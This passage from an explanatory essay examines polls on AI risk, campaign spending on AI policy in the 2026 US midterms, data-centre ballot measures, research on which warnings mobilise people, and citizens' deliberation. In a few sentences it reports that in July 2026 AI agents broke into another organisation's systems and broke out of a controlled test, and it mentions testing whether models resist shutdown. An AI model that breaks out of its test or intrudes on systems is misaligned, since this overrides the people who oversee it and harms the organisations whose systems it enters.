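|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage its risks: about 80 per cent | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20 per cent |
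| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | More important to develop AI safely and responsibly: 73 per cent | More important to stay ahead of the rest of the world: 23 per cent |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing AI development would be good: 55 per cent | It would be bad: 13 per cent |
| AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | AI is developing too fast: 64 per cent | About right: 27 per cent; too slow: 8 per cent |

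Few people would object to developing AI "safely and responsibly", which may be why support for caution looks overwhelming in the first two rows. Slowing down is a more specific proposal, and only 55 per cent called it good. About a third were unsure or did not answer. Even that question left out the possible drawbacks of a slowdown. Many people in the CBS survey seem to have wanted both a slower pace and a lead over China, which may be hard to combine.

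Many people in both parties are concerned about AI, but concern is more common among Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

### What changed after the summer's incidents

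Polls that used the same wording before and after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's systems, can show whether the incident changed public opinion.

Since March, Reuters/Ipsos has asked whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. The share who answered "negative" rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest so far. But with about 1,280 people in each poll, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 4 points. The August poll also came after the July incident, so comparing it with September would miss people's immediate reaction.

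In October, 62 per cent of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same as in August 2025. This is the closest we have to a comparison of opinion before and after the incidents, and it suggests that the incidents changed few minds on that question. They may have made people who already believed this surer of it or more attentive to it, which the question would not measure.

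In Fox News polls, the share of registered voters who were extremely or very concerned about AI rose by 7 percentage points in two years, to 63 per cent in December 2025.

Comparing questions with different wording can create a trend where none exists. The polls in the first two rows of the table asked different people different questions, so they do not establish that support for caution fell from 80 to 73 per cent in nine months. A similar problem may explain why two works that cite surveys by the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risk, contradict each other. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60 per cent of people have consistently worried about losing control of AI. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, claims that this share fell from 67 to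 36 per cent in two years.

### Safety and innovation in other countries

People outside the United States also favour caution. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians. In it, 72 per cent said the government should prioritise managing risks over driving innovation. About 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent. However, the question supplied the risk figures, which experts dispute, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing to wait.

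Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to compare whole policies. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal prioritised either safety or innovation, put either the government or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. This is a conjoint experiment, the same method Zou used for subscription plans.

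Respondents chose proposals that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation (about 56 per cent of the time against 44 per cent). Some pairs would have contained two proposals with the same priority. If half did, people chose the safety proposal about 62 per cent of the time when the priorities differed (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 62 = 56). This preference is clear but much less lopsided than the answers to the Reuters/Ipsos question.

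Who was in charge and whether the rules were international mattered only about a quarter as much. Respondents slightly preferred government to companies and international rules to national ones. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to be statistically significant in China. Any treaty on AI would need both the United States and China, but American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

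People who knew more about AI and people who considered it risky were more likely to agree that it requires regulation. This is consistent with the finding that people who know less about AI are often keener on it, though both are only correlations. Highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between political ideology and support for AI regulation, but an earlier German survey suggests that politics can matter. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews conducted with 1,506 people in June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on which party people intended to vote for and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The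 studies differ in date, country and questions, so they do not necessarily conflict. Still, no party backs a hypothetical proposal, so some of the agreement across parties may disappear once politicians start arguing about an actual bill.

### Why majority support can produce little law

A legislator has more to fear from a few voters who care strongly about an issue than from many who merely have an opinion. Suppose 70,000 of a legislator's constituents favour a safety rule and 30,000 oppose it. If 1 per cent of the supporters and 4 per cent of the opponents would change their vote over it, backing the rule wins 700 votes and loses 1,200. The legislator would be safer voting against the rule, even though a poll would show 70 per cent support for it.

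AI is a low-priority issue for most people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. A year later, only 1 per cent of US voters named AI as the country's biggest issue.

Neither American party is clearly identified with AI safety. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party to handle AI, and only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better at it. Voters who want safer AI therefore have no obvious way to vote for it. If one party took up the issue, these voters would have a clear choice, but the other party might then oppose regulation just because its rival supported it.

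People who favour regulation also disagree about who should do it. In a Fox News poll, 28 per cent chose the technology industry itself, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Politicians and lobbyists similarly disagree about whether a single federal law should override state AI laws. A company that wants weak rules can support a weak federal law and still claim to favour regulation.

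Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. A federal bill needs majorities in the House and the Senate and usually the president's signature, and opponents in the Senate can normally stop it unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. An industry that opposes a bill needs to stop it at only one of these stages.

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States. They found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy after controlling for the preferences of wealthy people and organised interest groups. Critics replied that average and wealthy Americans usually want the same things, so ordinary citizens often get their way even if they aren't the cause. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* argues that money is most powerful on technical issues that few people follow, and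 loses much of its power once an issue starts to decide elections. It acknowledges that American gun control is an exception, because years of intense public pressure have achieved little in Congress.

### AI in the midterm elections

In an NBC exit poll for the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But most voters considered the economy or the state of democracy the country's top issue, according to a poll of about 80,000 voters in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

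In another election-day poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. HeadTopics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* reports that the topic still ranked last of the five in the survey, behind concerns such as the cost of living and government corruption. The 56 per cent is consistent with the 1 per cent who named AI as the biggest issue in June, because a voter can have many major concerns but can name only one as the biggest.

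People do not always vote according to their opinion on an issue. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

#### Ballot measures on data centres

A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue without abandoning their party. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limiting development in 40 of them. They approved five complete bans and 12 partial ones. In Granville, Ohio, 82 per cent voted for a restriction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

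These results do not represent the whole country, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people have already organised against a project. Many measures were narrow. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that the most common kind capped a data centre's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and that some restrictions would last only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval.

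The measures against data centres responded mainly to local worries about electricity, water, noise and land. They do not require anyone to test an AI model, and a company that can't build in one town can train the same model elsewhere. Enough local bans could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but they would also benefit the owners of existing data centres by reducing competition.

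Opposition to data centres may partly reflect wider concern about AI. In the CBS News exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. People worried about AI have few chances to vote on it directly, and a vote on a data centre may be the nearest substitute.

#### Candidates and campaign money

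Several candidates who criticised the industry won. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the Republican governor after proposing to suspend new data centre projects. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in the House of Representatives. However, Democrats did well almost everywhere, and about four in ten voters told the AP that they were voting partly to oppose President Trump, so Hinojosa might have won without mentioning data centres.

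Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy. Both got money from the AI industry, but they wanted different rules. The table uses NDTV Profit's figures.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Backers | Anthropic and AI safety advocates | The investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
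| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two of its races still uncalled |

Leading the Future's success rate of about 85 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because many of the candidates it backed were in safe seats. The candidates Public First backed won less often, but the figures do not show how many of them would have won without its money.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote an AI regulation bill in New York and ran for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June, even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Bores said the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026).

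Industry money became a liability in some places. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. In South Carolina, two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Graham, a Republican, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis that Bot Mutiny summarises.

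Campaign spending doesn't guarantee a politician's support either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor, who then supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. But if the network aims to prevent strict federal rules, a few sympathetic senators could be enough to stop or weaken a bill.

In these elections, the side that wanted stricter rules spent more, and Anthropic supplied part of its money. This does not fit well with the usual account of a cautious public facing an AI industry united against regulation. The money may help safety legislation pass, but it also gives Anthropic influence over which rules the legislation's supporters ask for.

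### Which warnings move people

Campaigners who want to increase AI's salience have to decide which risks to talk about. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk (human extinction or a similar catastrophe), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

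Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that jobs and children have the most potential to mobilise people, but the test measured which messages people found compelling, not what they did afterwards. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, because many thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, so they have an interest in finding messages that work.

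The list did not include environmental damage. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* describes a British trial by the Social Change Lab, with 3,467 adults, in which environmental harm was the most mobilising theme. It scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a rating. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

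Extinction was the least mobilising of the themes tested in both studies, but their results on jobs conflict. Britons and Americans may differ, or people may find a message about jobs convincing without wanting to sign anything. The success of the data centre measures fits the British result, since the harms were local and residents could vote to stop them.

There is good evidence that talk of extinction does not make people less concerned about harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination, although some researchers worry that it does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present harms, which most people worried about more anyway.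 The experiments do not show that newspapers and legislators, who have limited space and time, will give both the same attention.

Others worry about wording that describes an AI system as if it thinks or wants things. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 Americans surveyed before and after reading three articles. Most read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, written either with or without human-like language. For example, one version referred to how the models "think" where the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like wording made little or no difference to opinions.

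A separate group of 97 people read articles about severe risks from AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues measured the change in opinion with a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if opinions changed / probability of the data if they did not

People's view of AI's impact on society became more negative (Bayes factor about 147,000), and they lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). A Bayes factor of 1 would favour neither a change nor no change. The evidence on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI was inconclusive.

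The content of the articles seems to matter more than the style, at least in a single session. The result on society is more convincing than the result on safety testing, because participants answered the same question about society before and after reading. The questions about safety testing differed, so some of that change may come from the questions. Participants gave their second answers soon after reading, and the study did not measure whether they acted on their views.

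### Whether to lead with extinction risk

The main argument against leading with extinction is that it doesn't make people act. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They think this is why years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* adds that the prospect of a disaster that kills everyone makes people feel powerless. It contrasts the roughly 300 people who attended the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns about extinction risk, with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a protest, but the data centre campaign also got what it wanted.

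Campaigners may also lose credibility if they predict a catastrophe that does not happen. Warnings about lost jobs or harmful companion chatbots are easier to check and can attract people who think extinction is unlikely.

The case for leading with extinction is that if it is the main danger, a campaign about something else may win laws that do nothing to prevent it. People who are angry about electricity bills, for example, will ask for limits on data centres, but they have no particular reason to ask for tests of whether an AI model would resist being shut down.

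Supporters of campaigning on nearer harms reply that narrow laws can become broader. In Britain, the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, who had seen many posts about self-harm online, added to the pressure for the Online Safety Act, which regulates much more than self-harm. AI rules that begin with child safety could similarly lead to testing, reporting and independent oversight. But the essay that makes this argument calls it the least proven of its claims.

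Honesty is also a reason to talk about extinction. A campaigner who is most afraid of extinction but talks only about jobs is hiding her real reason, and people who discover this may trust her less. She can avoid the problem by campaigning only about harms she also thinks are serious, and by being open about her other concerns.

The message tests are weaker evidence against extinction warnings than they appear. A ranking always puts something last, even if every message works. The tests also came before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of a controlled test and gave the public a real example of humans losing control of AI. Many voters already accept part of the argument too. In October, 62 per cent thought that AI could endanger humanity.

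The best argument also depends on the audience. A three-person team at ControlAI, a British campaign group, used the extinction argument to persuade more than 100 members of parliament to support AI safety measures publicly. Legislators have time to hear a longer argument, and one meeting can change a vote in parliament. The evidence therefore supports talking to legislators about extinction and leading with nearer harms in mass campaigns, as long as those campaigns ask for rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction, such as a requirement for independent testing of AI models before release. A limit on a data centre's electricity would not reduce that risk.

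### Public deliberation

Public deliberation tries to find out what people would think if they had time, balanced information and a chance to hear each other's arguments, whereas campaigners try to move opinion in a direction they have already chosen.

Organisers of a citizens' panel or assembly use a lottery to choose a group, often of 50 to 150 people, that resembles the population. Over several days the members question experts who disagree with each other, discuss the issue in small groups and agree on recommendations. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which usually involves more people and doesn't ask them to agree. Participants answer a questionnaire, read a balanced briefing, discuss it, question experts and answer the same questionnaire again.

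In October 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Overall, participants viewed AI's impact more favourably afterwards. Most also came to accept chatbots behaving in human-like ways or using past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew.

Deliberation evidently does not always make people more cautious about AI. But Meta, which makes chatbots, helped choose the topic. Participants discussed how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should build more powerful AI, and on that second question they might have reached a conclusion less welcome to Meta. A fair process needs an organiser with no stake in the answer, or at least briefing materials that critics of the industry have approved.

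Opinions can change a great deal during such an event. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend called America in One Room. The share of Republicans there who wanted undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79 per cent before the event to 40 per cent afterwards. The researchers also surveyed a comparison group of similar people who had not attended.

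A shift of this size also shows the method's main political weakness, which is that only the participants change their minds. A legislator who follows an AI panel's advice may therefore have to defend it to voters who never heard the arguments.

Deliberation has the best chance of affecting policy when a government commits in advance to responding. Ireland asked an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. In 2017, 64 per cent of the members voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. The government then held a referendum, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban.

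A government could ask a similar assembly whether AI companies should need permission before training more powerful models, and promise a vote in parliament on its answer. The government would have to act quickly, because an assembly can take a year to organise and AI may have changed considerably by the time the assembly reports.
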